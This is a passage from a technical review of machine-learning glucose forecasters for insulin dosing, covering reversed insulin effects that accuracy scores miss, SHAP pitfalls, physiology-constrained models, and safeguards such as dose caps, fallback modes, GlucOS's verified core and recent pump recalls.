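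A model can also learn to ignore insulin. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (Shakeri, 2025) calls this driver-blindness. Glucose changes slowly, so recent readings predict it fairly well, while logged meal times are often off by 15 to 30 minutes and carbohydrate estimates by 20 to 40%. In the studies it reviewed, adding insulin, meals and activity typically lowered the error by 5–10% at 30 minutes and 10–20% at an hour. But in one study on the OhioT1DM dataset, removing them lowered the error by about 0.3 mg/dL.

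### Why a display can tolerate this and a dosing tool cannot

A displayed forecast can rely on a misleading correlation as long as the wearer keeps dosing in the same way. DLinear, a simple model, forecasts each input series separately, so insulin cannot affect its glucose forecast, yet it gave the most timely warnings of lows in two of Namazi and Shakeri's four trials. But even a displayed forecast can fail after an unusual dose. If someone accidentally takes a meal bolus twice, a model that has learned that insulin raises glucose will forecast a rise as glucose begins to fall.

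A tool that compares doses breaks the correlation every time it runs, because it asks the model about combinations of food and insulin that the person never chose. With the scoring formula that Prendin and colleagues used, and again a forecast of 200 mg/dL without a bolus, the recommended dose depends on the model's insulin effect as follows:

| Change in the forecast per unit of insulin | Dose with the best score |
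|---|---|
| −20 mg/dL | 3.9 units |
| −10 mg/dL | 7.3 units |
| −5 mg/dL | 11.4 units |
| −2 mg/dL | 11.4 units |
| None, or a rise | 0 units |

If a unit really lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, 11.4 units would lower it by 228 mg/dL, more than the 200 mg/dL the person started with. In this tool, a model that gets the direction right but badly underestimates insulin's effect is therefore more dangerous than one that gets the direction wrong, which would only leave high glucose untreated. A model with the direction wrong would be dangerous in a tool that also acts at low glucose, because it would recommend insulin to raise glucose.

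### Two networks with nearly the same error

Prendin and colleagues chose one woman from OhioT1DM because she logged her meals and insulin more consistently than the other 11 participants. They trained two recurrent networks, each with a single layer of 64 LSTM units, on her first six weeks of data and tested them on her last ten days. The networks differed only in that one received her raw insulin and carbohydrate entries and the other received the converted ones.

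At 30 minutes, the RMSE was 21.43 mg/dL with the raw entries and 21.67 with the converted ones. At 60 minutes, it was 33.16 and 33.45, respectively. Both networks had a time gain of 10 minutes at the shorter horizon and 15 at the longer one. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the raw-entry network, though the difference was tiny.

In a SHAP analysis, which divides a model's output among its inputs, insulin raised the raw-entry network's forecast at both horizons, and carbohydrates had a weak effect with no consistent direction at 30 minutes. In the other network, carbohydrates mostly raised the forecast and insulin mostly lowered it.

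The researchers then gave each network to the dosing tool, which could recommend a correction starting two hours after a meal if glucose was above 180 mg/dL. They replayed five eight-hour periods after meals in a simulation fitted to the woman's data. With the raw-entry network, the tool recommended no corrections, so median time in range stayed at the recorded 60.9%. With the converted entries and 30-minute forecasts, it recommended a median of one correction and 4.3 units per period, and time in range rose to 80.7%. With 60-minute forecasts, time in range rose to 79.2% with 2.4 units. Median time below 70 mg/dL was zero in every case.

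One person and five post-meal periods are enough to show that models with similar accuracy can learn opposite insulin effects, but not to estimate how often this happens. The woman's unusually complete log probably made the right effects easier to learn. The replay also favored models in which insulin lowers glucose, because it relied on physiological equations that assume the same. Since Prendin and colleagues selected periods without further food or corrections, the test provides little evidence about whether the tool would cause low glucose in ordinary life.

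### How SHAP works and where it misleads

SHAP applies a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. With *M* inputs, the contribution of input *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in the output when input *j* becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. With two inputs there are only two orders. Take a model in which

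$$\text{forecast} = 45 + 0.9 \times \text{glucose} - 15 \times \text{units}$$

and suppose that glucose averages 150 mg/dL and the dose averages 2 units, independently of each other. The average forecast is then 150. For a glucose of 200 and a dose of 4 units, the forecast is 165. Revealing the insulin first moves the output from 150 to 120, and revealing it second moves it from 195 to 165. Both changes are −30, so that is insulin's contribution. Glucose contributes +45, and the two add up to the 15 mg/dL by which this forecast exceeds the average.

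When inputs are correlated, SHAP can credit insulin with an effect on a forecast that doesn't use it. Suppose a model forecasts glucose as 100 plus the grams of carbohydrate, and the person always takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams. An average meal of 30 grams gives a forecast of 130, and a meal of 60 grams gives 160. Because a dose of 6 units implies a 60-gram meal, revealing the dose before the carbohydrate raises the expected forecast by 30, while revealing it afterwards changes nothing. SHAP averages these two changes and credits insulin with +15.

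Software can avoid this by varying the inputs independently. The model then has to make predictions for cases such as 6 units of insulin without food, where the training data contain few or no examples and the output may be arbitrary. A dosing tool needs predictions for such cases anyway, so a developer may as well test them directly.

Prendin and colleagues point out that SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs and cannot identify causes in the body. If exercise regularly lowered someone's glucose after meals, a model might learn that carbohydrates have little effect, and SHAP would accurately show what the model had learned. Someone who knows the physiology has to recognize the mistake. This is easy when the model predicts that insulin raises glucose, but much harder when it predicts that insulin lowers glucose by half the true amount.

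The same bolus can be too large for one meal and too small for another, so separate contributions for insulin and carbohydrate do not capture its effect well. In *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events*, Ur Rehman, Contreras and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated SHAP interaction values, which measure how much insulin and carbohydrate together change the output beyond their separate effects. Their models are random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on whether a low or high will follow within four hours of a meal. To explain single predictions, they used LIME, which makes small changes to one case and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

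### Changing only the insulin

The most direct test is to change only the insulin input and see how the forecast responds. Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, did this with LSTM networks trained on 10 virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator, a widely used computer model of type 1 diabetes. After an insulin dose without food, the networks tended to forecast a rise in glucose, while the rule-based forecaster in the Loop app, which models insulin and carbohydrates separately, forecast a fall close to the simulated one.

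On ordinary test data, the LSTM was much more accurate than Loop, with a 30-minute RMSE of 11.57 mg/dL against 18.46. Lee and colleagues then used each forecaster in a dosing tool that tried 50 random boluses at every meal and chose the one with the lowest forecast risk over four hours. Median time in range was 77.1% with the LSTM and 86.2% with Loop, and time below 70 mg/dL was 4.3% and 2.6%, respectively. The LSTM's four-hour error was 22.7 mg/dL for combinations of food and insulin like those in its training data and 62.8 mg/dL for other combinations. Loop's error was about 50 mg/dL in both cases.

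The comparison may favor Loop because the simulator, like Loop, consists of physiological equations with separate insulin and meal effects. Lee and colleagues expect well-trained machine-learning models to beat rule-based ones eventually. They also think the problem might be milder in records from automated systems, where insulin follows carbohydrates less closely.

Later results give little support to that hope. Namazi and Shakeri trained models on simulated Control-IQ records, then multiplied future basal insulin by factors from 0 to 4 or added boluses of various sizes. Six of the models got the direction of the basal effect right in only 4.7–9.5% of cases after four hours. This is far worse than random guessing, so these models had learned the effect in reverse. For boluses, they got the direction right in 48–86% of cases.

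Predicting the direction of insulin's effect correctly did not lead to good doses. The linear model ARIMAX, which had the best bolus score, picked the best of 14 bolus options in 6% of episodes, about as often as chance. The most successful model picked it in 31%, but always choosing the same option, selected in hindsight, would have been right in 47.5%. The scoring stopped after four hours, so it may have favored large doses that would cause low glucose later, but the models' choices were poor even by that standard.

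Such a test is also limited on real records because nobody knows what glucose would have done after a different dose. It can check only the direction and approximate size of the change in the forecast. If a person's correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, an extra unit should lower a forecast for several hours ahead by about 50 mg/dL. A simulator can show the exact effect, but only for a simulated person. Shakeri recommends running insulin-only and carbohydrate-only tests in simulators and comparing every model with a version that receives only glucose.

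### Building the effect into the model

The easiest remedy is to convert doses into insulin on board, as Prendin and colleagues did. This gives the network a smooth curve over the hours when insulin acts instead of an isolated spike at mealtime, but it is not dependable by itself. In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) gave several networks both the raw and the converted entries from 25 users of automated insulin delivery in AZT1D. Their LSTM almost always forecast higher glucose after an added correction bolus.

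Their own proposal is a hybrid model, which combines a neural network with a short physiological equation:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -k\,(G - G_b) - s \times \text{insulin on board} + c \times \text{carbohydrate on board}$$

In the equation, glucose *G* drifts back toward a usual level *G_b*, active insulin lowers it, and unabsorbed carbohydrate raises it. The strengths of the insulin and carbohydrate effects, *s* and *c*, are specific to each person and cannot be negative. Training penalizes the network for differing from the recorded glucose and from the equation's forecast. The network alone produces the final forecast, so the equation influences how the forecast responds to insulin but does not guarantee that more insulin will lower it.

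To test whether the model had learned what insulin does, Zhang and colleagues added a 2-unit correction when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The errors in the table are medians for the period with complete basal insulin records.

| Model | Mean absolute error, 60 min | Expected response to a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological equation alone | 28.0 mg/dL | 100% |
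| Hybrid | 25.0 mg/dL | 85% |
| Same network without the equation | 23.7 mg/dL | 71% |
| Transformer | 24.3 mg/dL | 41% |
| Gated recurrent unit (similar to an LSTM) | 23.0 mg/dL | 11% |
| LSTM | 24.4 mg/dL | 1% |

The gated recurrent unit had the lowest error but nearly always got the effect of the correction dose wrong. In the period without basal records, the hybrid was the most accurate at 30 and 60 minutes, so including physiology does not always reduce accuracy. However, the two parts of the hybrid's training penalty mostly pushed the network's weights in opposite directions, which is expected if a model fits the records better by learning a wrong insulin effect.

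The hybrid's response was also far too small for dosing. Two units of insulin lowered its median 60-minute forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. At about 2 mg/dL per unit, the scoring formula above would give a dose of more than 11 units for a forecast of 200 mg/dL. Zhang and colleagues propose the model for early warnings, a more suitable use.

Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) write in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* that hybrid models can lose their physiological grounding as their learned part becomes more flexible. They penalize the model during training for ranking treatments in the wrong order, which requires knowing which treatment lowers glucose more, but not by how much.

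*Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) instead penalizes a model whenever its response to insulin or carbohydrate falls outside a plausible range. The range for insulin lies entirely below zero, so a model that ignores insulin is also penalized. On virtual adults who were not in the training data, the score for responding in the right direction rose from 0.48 to 0.94, but RMSE also rose, from 12.7 to 14.7 mg/dL at one hour and from 18.3 to 24.9 mg/dL at two hours.

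In the same comparison, an LSTM trained with a ranking penalty had a direction score of 0.90 and a 60-minute RMSE of only 8.3 mg/dL, but its response to insulin was less than half as strong. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues caution that their penalty acts at sampled points during training and does not guarantee the right response everywhere. The permitted range is also the same for everyone, whereas insulin sensitivity varies widely.

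A hard constraint can prevent a model from learning that insulin raises glucose. The model in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts each 15-minute change in glucose as the sum of a straight-line part and a flexible part. The flexible part's slope has a calculable upper limit, and training must make the straight-line weight on insulin negative enough to outweigh it, so more insulin always lowers the forecast change. This guarantee covers only one step, and a two-hour forecast chains eight. Because the condition allows for the worst case, it may also force a stronger insulin effect than the data support. That would tend to make correction doses too small, which is safer than making them too large.

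In 10 virtual adults with regular meals, time in range was 90.1% when this model was used for dosing and 85.9% with the standard bolus formula. Practically no time was spent below 70 mg/dL with either. But the new method also penalized forecast lows more heavily than highs and used each person's previous doses, so the constraint may account for only part of the improvement.

The last option is a model simple enough to read. In a physiological equation, a single visible number gives the effect of insulin, and the equation in the table responded correctly every time, though its error was somewhat higher. That number can still be unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues refitted their equation to resampled days, its estimate of a person's usual glucose was always stable, but with basal records its estimate of insulin's strength was stable in only 72% of fits. *Interpretable Mechanistic Representations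 for Meal-level Glycemic Control in the Wild* (2023) describes a model for people whose actual insulin levels had not been measured. The data could determine only the product of insulin sensitivity and another parameter, so a clinician could not have read the sensitivity from the model.

Linear models are readable too, but ARIMAX still reversed the effect of basal insulin about 95% of the time. Readability lets a reviewer look for this mistake in the model's weights. Accuracy would not have revealed it. Even when *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) gave a personalized physiological model the actual future meals and insulin, overall accuracy barely changed.

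### Who needs an explanation

Developers need to find systematic errors before release. SHAP is useful for screening, but insulin-response tests across many people, glucose levels and times of day provide better evidence. Clinicians have less use for knowing how much each input contributed to an individual forecast. They need to know how strong an insulin effect the system uses for their patient, which settings change it, and in which groups developers have tested it.

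A wearer has a few seconds to decide on a bolus. A short message such as "no meal logged since 9:00" or "2 units still active" can help because it points to an input the wearer can check. A chart of SHAP values probably would not help, and a plausible explanation could make a wrong dose more convincing. Ur Rehman and colleagues argue that patients and clinicians need transparent models to make informed decisions. However, their study and the one by Prendin and colleagues measured predictions and simulated glucose, not whether explanations improved anyone's decisions. Participants in the Omnipod 5 calculator trial accepted most recommendations unchanged, so many users would probably seldom consult an explanation.

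After an injury, investigators have to reconstruct how the software calculated a particular dose. They need the sensor readings and log entries as the software received them, the software version, the forecasts for the doses it evaluated, and any limits it applied. They can then rerun the calculation, changing one input at a time.

### Whether to require interpretability

Prendin and colleagues want interpretation tools to be standard in evaluating glucose models, especially those used for dosing. The consensus guidelines by Jacobs and colleagues also stress explainability and interpretability. The main argument is that a model can learn a reversed or weak insulin effect that doesn't show up in its accuracy scores and may go unnoticed until an unusual situation arises.

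A clinical trial may not reveal that a model has failed to learn what insulin does. If a serious error never occurred in a three-month trial with 240 people, its true rate could still be as high as about one per 7,300 days of use. At that rate, 100,000 users would experience about 5,000 cases a year.

The opposing argument is that patients need good outcomes, not explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials show they work. Requiring a readable model could exclude a more accurate one, and explanation methods can mislead, as the SHAP example with correlated inputs shows. A maximum dose or an automatic insulin cutoff works regardless of why the forecast was wrong.

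These are good reasons not to require every model to be interpretable, but trials and safeguards are still not enough. A dose limit can reduce an overdose without making the dose right, and a trial tests one version of the software in one group of people. Requiring the model to behave correctly, rather than to have understandable inner workings, would resolve much of the disagreement. A tester can add a unit of insulin to the model's input and check whether the predicted glucose falls by a sensible amount without understanding the network's weights.

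Such a test takes little effort, and developers can repeat it after every update. It would have caught the reversed effects in the networks of Prendin et al. and Lee et al. before any dosing tool used them. For software that only displays a forecast, publishing the result would probably be enough. A model that compares doses should have to pass the test, however low its RMSE, and then show separately that it chooses good doses, because models that usually predicted the direction of a bolus's effect correctly often chose poor doses.

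## Safeguards between the forecast and the dose

A forecaster that passes every accuracy and insulin-response test will still be wrong sometimes, so a dosing system also needs software between the model and the pump to limit the harm from wrong forecasts. This software rejects implausible inputs, tracks insulin already given, caps the dose, stops delivery when glucose is heading low, and switches to a simpler mode when it lacks reliable data. These safeguards can work even when the forecast is wrong, but several rely on the same sensor as the forecast.

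### Checking the inputs

Before each calculation, the software can check that a reading is recent, within the sensor's range and plausible given the previous reading. If glucose seems to drop from 140 to 60 mg/dL in 5 minutes, the sensor has almost certainly failed. But these checks cannot catch a sensor that reads consistently too low, like the faulty Libre 3 sensors of 2025, because each reading looks normal.

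The code that handles gaps in the readings needs as much care as the forecasting model. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software. If the sensor lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software filled in the wrong trend. Control-IQ+, Tandem's newer controller, could then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn Control-IQ+ off and rely on their programmed basal rates. The FDA lists the cause only as a software design change, but a storage error is plausible because 255 is the largest number that fits in eight bits.

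Deliberately false data are harder to detect than faults because an attacker can make them look plausible. The main protection is to have the sensor, controller and pump confirm each other's identity and reject altered messages. The FDA reviewed the cybersecurity of the Omnipod 5 controller before clearing it. Insulet, the manufacturer, also had to list all the software in the device, including other companies' code. Such a list lets a manufacturer quickly check whether a newly discovered weakness affects its product.

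### Counting the insulin already given

If glucose is 210 mg/dL, the target is 110 and the correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, the controller gives 2 units. That insulin has barely started to act by the next two readings, so glucose is still about 210. Without a record of earlier doses, the controller would give 2 more units each time, for a total of 6, which is enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. Subtracting insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act, reduces the second and third doses to almost nothing.

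The count of insulin on board comes from the pump's log and a curve for how quickly insulin wears off. It does not depend on the glucose forecast, so a controller can use it as a separate limit. If the controller never lets insulin on board from corrections exceed 3 units, a wrong forecast cannot cause a further fall of more than about 150 mg/dL. This limits the damage but does not guarantee safety, since a fall of that size from 180 mg/dL would end at 30 mg/dL.

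The log can also be wrong, because it includes insulin that leaked at the infusion site and omits any dose the wearer took with a syringe.

### Limits on doses

With Prendin and colleagues' scoring formula, a model that underestimates insulin's effect can recommend 11.4 units when it forecasts a glucose of 200 mg/dL. If each unit actually lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, capping the dose at 4 units would leave glucose at about 120 mg/dL, even though the model still underestimates insulin's effect.

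A system that caps each dose also needs a limit on the total over several hours, because repeated small doses can add up to too much insulin. At one calculation every 5 minutes, a cap of 0.2 units per dose still allows 57.6 units a day. A 70-kilogram adult who needed the average amount in the Omnipod 5 trial would use about 43 units a day.

Limits have to fit the person as well. The FDA warned against using the Omnipod 5 controller in people who need less than 6 units of insulin a day, because nobody had evaluated its safety for them. Two units is a third of a day's insulin for a child at that threshold, but about 5% for the 70-kilogram adult. A limit that is too tight, though, leaves glucose high for longer. Control-IQ's rule of giving 60% of a correction, at most once an hour, is a compromise between this risk and that of giving too much insulin.

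Limits work best in code that is separate from the dose calculation. If the calculation is faulty, a separate limit can still cap an unexpected bolus, while a limit inside the calculation may fail along with it. In August 2025, Tandem began a recall because a software defect could cause an unexpected automatic correction bolus in pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. The recall covered 122,958 units, according to RegDataLab (2025).

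### Stopping before a predicted low

The Omnipod 5 controller can pause insulin based on current and predicted glucose, and the FDA describes Control-IQ+ similarly. A pause has a limited and delayed effect. For someone with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a 30-minute pause withholds half a unit, which leaves glucose about 25 mg/dL higher than it would have been. Most of that difference appears an hour or more later, when the withheld insulin would have been acting.

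Predictive suspension therefore works better against a slow fall overnight than against a meal bolus that was far too large. If the bolus was 3 units too large, glucose will end up 150 mg/dL too low, and even a two-hour pause offsets only 100 mg/dL of that. The wearer needs sugar, so the system should sound an alarm as well as pause insulin.

If a suspension rule uses the same forecast as the dose calculation, a forecast that is too high causes the controller to give too much insulin and also keeps the rule from stopping delivery. A second rule that uses only the current glucose reading and recent trend can catch some of these cases.

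### Falling back when readings stop

In its normal Automated Mode, Insulet's Omnipod 5 recalculates the insulin dose every 5 minutes. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, or a new sensor is warming up, it enters a fallback mode called Automated: Limited, which delivers insulin at no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

The basal rate is a sensible fallback because the wearer or a clinician set it in advance, and it needs neither a sensor nor a forecast. But it delivers too much insulin for someone who took too large a bolus just before the readings stopped, and that person could have a low within an hour or two. Someone who ate without taking a bolus needs more than the basal rate, but usually has longer to notice. Because too much insulin is the more urgent problem, it makes sense for the rule to allow less than the basal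 rate but never more.

The 20-minute threshold is another compromise. A shorter wait would take the system out of full automation at every brief loss of signal, while a longer one would let it dose on older information. Glucose changing by 2 mg/dL per minute already moves 40 mg/dL in 20 minutes. Participants in the Omnipod 5 trial spent about 95% of their time in Automated Mode, which leaves more than an hour a day outside it, so developers should test the other modes as carefully as normal operation.

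### GlucOS

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) describes an experimental system that lets the user install any learned dosing model, even a malicious one. The model runs outside a trusted core of about 5,100 lines of code, which reads the sensor, checks the model's proposals and commands the pump.

Every 5 minutes, the core receives two proposals for the basal rate over the next half hour. One comes from the learned model, which tries to anticipate meals. The other comes from a simple PID controller that uses only sensor readings and the insulin record. The core then compares the two models' insulin over the past three hours. In simplified form, the limit on extra insulin is

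$$\text{learned model's total} - \text{simple controller's total} \;\le\; 3 \times \text{hourly basal rate}$$

The core sends the learned model's proposal to the pump if it is within the limits, and otherwise adjusts it to fit.

Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct dosing algorithms give the same total insulin over a long enough period, because the body's needs determine the total. A better algorithm mainly improves the timing. If the learned model gives insulin for a meal that never comes, that insulin can replace the next three hours of basal insulin.

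The totals eventually balance, but glucose can dip before they do. For someone with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the model can give 3 units early, which would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL if nothing offset them. The body takes three hours to produce enough glucose to offset this insulin, but the insulin's effect peaks sooner. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could cause hypoglycemia.

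The core also checks the pump driver, the software that translates doses into commands for the pump. If a faulty driver sent a 3-unit command twice, the wearer would get 6 units. When the core finds an added, changed or missing command, it blocks further commands and switches to manual control. If the driver fails to pass on a cancellation, the core cancels the insulin itself.

A final check compares the observed change in glucose with the change that the core calculates from the insulin record. Glucose can fall faster than calculated during exercise or when a pump delivers insulin directly into a blood vessel. If the gap is below 30 mg/dL per hour, the core raises the glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If it is larger, the core stops insulin, and after two hours it alerts the user and switches to manual control. In one user's system, the gap exceeded the threshold 9% of the time over 90 days.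 The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, and exercise caused all five of the longer episodes that the researchers reviewed with him.

### Tests of GlucOS with faulty models and with people

The researchers tested the dose limits on 21 virtual people. The table gives average time in range.

| Age group | Simple controller | Learned model alone | Learned model within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
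| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

For adults and children, the limits preserved almost 90% of the learned model's advantage. For adolescents, they removed nearly all of it.

The researchers then simulated a malicious model by multiplying the learned model's doses by ten. Without the limits, the virtual people's glucose was always below 70 mg/dL, which would probably have killed real people. With the limits, average time in range was 78.2%, compared with 88.4% for the correct model without limits. A model that gave too little insulin produced similar results.

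The limits clearly prevented a catastrophe, but time in range does not establish that the doses were safe. Venugopalan and colleagues aim to keep time below 70 mg/dL under 4%, but they do not report time below 70 mg/dL for the malicious model with the limits in place. They also tested only extreme errors, and a model that gives slightly too much insulin might never reach the limits.

For the driver check, the researchers attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver so that it added, dropped and changed commands. The core detected every change. It raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

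Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS, but only one used it to deliver insulin. In his first week using only the learned model, his time in range was 97.2%, up from 96.3% with the simple controller, and his time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. The core used the learned model's proposal 39.9% of the time and the simple controller's 27.1%, and the two agreed in the remaining 33%. These results cover one week for one person whose glucose was already very well controlled, so they are evidence only that the system can run.

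The other six were students who used only the low-glucose alerts, for two months. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or by about 16 minutes a day, with a drop in all six. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the students paying more attention to their glucose while they were being studied. GlucOS forecasts glucose by fitting a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extending it by 15 minutes. With five readings, independent noise of 2 mg/dL in each produces an error of about 3.3 mg/dL in the forecast, compared with 10 mg/dL for a line through only the last two readings.

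### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a stated requirement for every possible input. Venugopalan and colleagues used Hoare logic, which states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. For a dose limit, it could look like this:

$$\{\,L \ge 0\,\}\quad d := \min(\max(p,\,0),\,L)\quad \{\,0 \le d \le L\,\}$$

Here *p* is the dose the model proposes, *L* is the limit and *d* is the dose the pump receives. If *L* is not negative, *d* is always between zero and *L* for every value of *p*, so nobody has to understand the neural network to rely on this bound. For example, if the limit is 1 unit and the network proposes 500, the pump receives 1.

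The researchers translated the insulin-delivery code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved properties of that code and of the security mechanisms, and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were correct. The bugs were in seemingly less critical parts, such as user settings, that affected the core algorithms in subtle ways.

The proofs apply to the Dafny version, but the phone runs a Swift version. The researchers translated between the two by hand, line by line, and tested each function, so a translation error is unlikely but possible. They also assume that the phone's operating system, the sensor and the pump work correctly and that nobody has tampered with them.

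The proofs do not cover the neural network's forecasts. Engineers can prove some properties of a network, especially a small one, for example that its output stays within a certain range. Cai and colleagues designed their model so that more insulin always lowers its forecast over one step. But such a proof applies only to the forecast, and the wearer's glucose may still fall by much more or much less than predicted.

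A proof about the wearer's glucose needs assumptions about the body. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a correction will never take glucose below 70 mg/dL, and assumes that 1 unit lowers glucose by at most 60 mg/dL. At 190 mg/dL with a 2-unit limit, the lowest possible result is

$$190 - 2 \times 60 = 70$$

The proof is mathematically correct, but its assumption fails if exercise then increases the effect to 80 mg/dL per unit, and glucose will end at 30 mg/dL. Assuming an effect of up to 80 mg/dL per unit would cover this case but reduce the permitted dose to 1.5 units, even on days without exercise.

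Sensor error raises the same problem. Venugopalan and colleagues included the wearer's true glucose in their proofs, although the running software cannot observe it. They proved that their check on glucose changes works as long as sensor errors stay within the manufacturer's stated bounds. A defective sensor's errors can exceed those bounds, and the proof then no longer applies.

### TSODE

The risk from a dose depends on how uncertain the forecast is, which fixed limits don't account for. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (November 2025) describes TSODE, a controller that adjusts for this uncertainty. Every 3 minutes, a learned policy proposes a bolus of 0 to 3 units, and a neural network forecasts the next 30 minutes of glucose with that dose. A safety gate then checks that neither the forecast glucose level nor its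 rate of fall crosses a danger threshold, using conformal prediction to set a margin for error.

If the dose fails the check, the software searches for the largest reduced dose that passes. For example, if a 2-unit dose fails, it tries 1 unit, and if that passes, it tries 1.5. If no dose passes, it gives none. Fixed limits on insulin on board and late-night doses then apply.

The gate has two weaknesses. It covers only the next 30 minutes, so a dose that will cause a low after 90 minutes could pass. The software also bypasses the gate when glucose is high and rising. This avoids delays in treating a meal, but it removes the check when the policy is likely to propose large doses.

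The researchers tested TSODE only on virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator. The table gives the group averages over 14 days.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basal rate and meal doses | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| MPC with a learned policy | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a time in range of 87.9%, which matches the average for the three adults whose results the paper lists individually. With TSODE, the virtual adults spent about two hours a day below 70 mg/dL, more than twice the American Diabetes Association limit of 4% of the day that Venugopalan and colleagues cite. The other controllers were a weak comparison because they were badly tuned. The PID controller left people with low glucose for more than five hours a day, and the meal-dosing rule achieved 15% time in range.

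The simulation also cannot show how well TSODE would work in ordinary life. The virtual adults ate the same four meals at the same times every day, and TSODE gave some insulin ahead of scheduled meals. The tests did not include skipped meals, exercise or failed infusion sites. The researchers did not run TSODE with the gate switched off, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

### DuoLoop

In both GlucOS and TSODE, the forecaster and the safeguards use the same sensor. If two independent checks each miss 1 in 100 dangerous doses, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But if the same false reading causes both checks to fail, the second adds no protection. A sensor that reads too high could make both GlucOS controllers propose too much insulin.

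*An AI-embedded, Wearable Dual Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoLoop, a system with a safeguard in the insulin itself, which is bound to a polymer. When glucose is high, it attaches to the polymer and weakens the polymer's binding to the insulin, so more insulin is released. As glucose falls, the release slows, so some of the insulin should stay bound if a false sensor reading leads to too large a dose.

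DuoLoop also has a neural network that forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and a PID controller that uses the forecast to estimate how fast glucose is changing. He and colleagues tested the complete system in diabetic rats. Glucose was in the normal range 98.8% of the time with DuoLoop and 92.1% of the time with ordinary insulin and the same type of forecaster and controller.

The study defines normal glucose as 2.8 to 11.1 mmol/L (about 50 to 200 mg/dL), so some readings that would be seriously low in a person count as normal. Its figures for low glucose are also inconsistent, though both sets show a similar improvement. The introduction gives 0.52% with DuoLoop and 4.01% with ordinary insulin, but the results section gives those figures for high glucose, and 0.65% and 3.89% for low glucose.

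The protection against overdoses appears limited. When the researchers deliberately gave 20% more than the algorithm recommended, the glucose-responsive insulin still caused low blood glucose. They also did not report feeding the controller false sensor readings, the danger DuoLoop is meant to address. The doses do not carry over to people. Single injections went up to 25 units per kilogram, about 40 times what adults in the Omnipod 5 trial used per kilogram in a whole day.

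### When a protective stop causes harm

Pump users have no long-acting insulin in reserve, so stopping insulin when a forecast is in doubt can lead to ketoacidosis. Venugopalan and colleagues concluded that stopping can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin is on board. However, their own check on glucose changes could stop insulin for someone whose glucose is 300 mg/dL but falling quickly.

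A recall in November 2026 involved another kind of protective stop. Insulin pumps sound an alarm when they detect a blockage, such as a kinked tube, because a blocked pump delivers no insulin. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), certain Tandem Mobi pumps could sound this alarm when nothing was blocked. The false alarm then stopped insulin delivery, as a real blockage would, until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery.

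By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The FDA published its notice on November 25 and put the recall in Class I, as *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) also reports. As with the Libre 3 recall, such reports do not prove cause, and they do not give a rate without the number of pumps in use. The fault was in detecting blockages, and a perfect glucose forecast would not have prevented it.

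An earlier Mobi fault had a similar effect. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) records the correction, which the agency classified on November 5, 2025. The pump could wrongly detect a motor problem and stop delivering insulin, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 4, according to MedTech Dive.

The harm from stopping insulin depends on how long the stop lasts. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, a 20-minute stop withholds a third of a unit, while an eight-hour stop during sleep withholds 8 units. The Mobi's suspension delivered no insulin and lasted until someone acted. The Omnipod 5's response to missing readings is safer because it can continue basal insulin and ends when readings return.

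A pump cannot automatically resume after every blockage alarm, because a real blockage requires the user to change the tubing or infusion site. But it can recheck for a blockage before stopping insulin, and sound a louder alarm or alert another person if the user does not respond. Developers should test how often each safeguard misses a real danger, how often it stops insulin unnecessarily, how long those stops last and how much insulin they withhold.

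## Memory, energy and connectivity limits on worn devices

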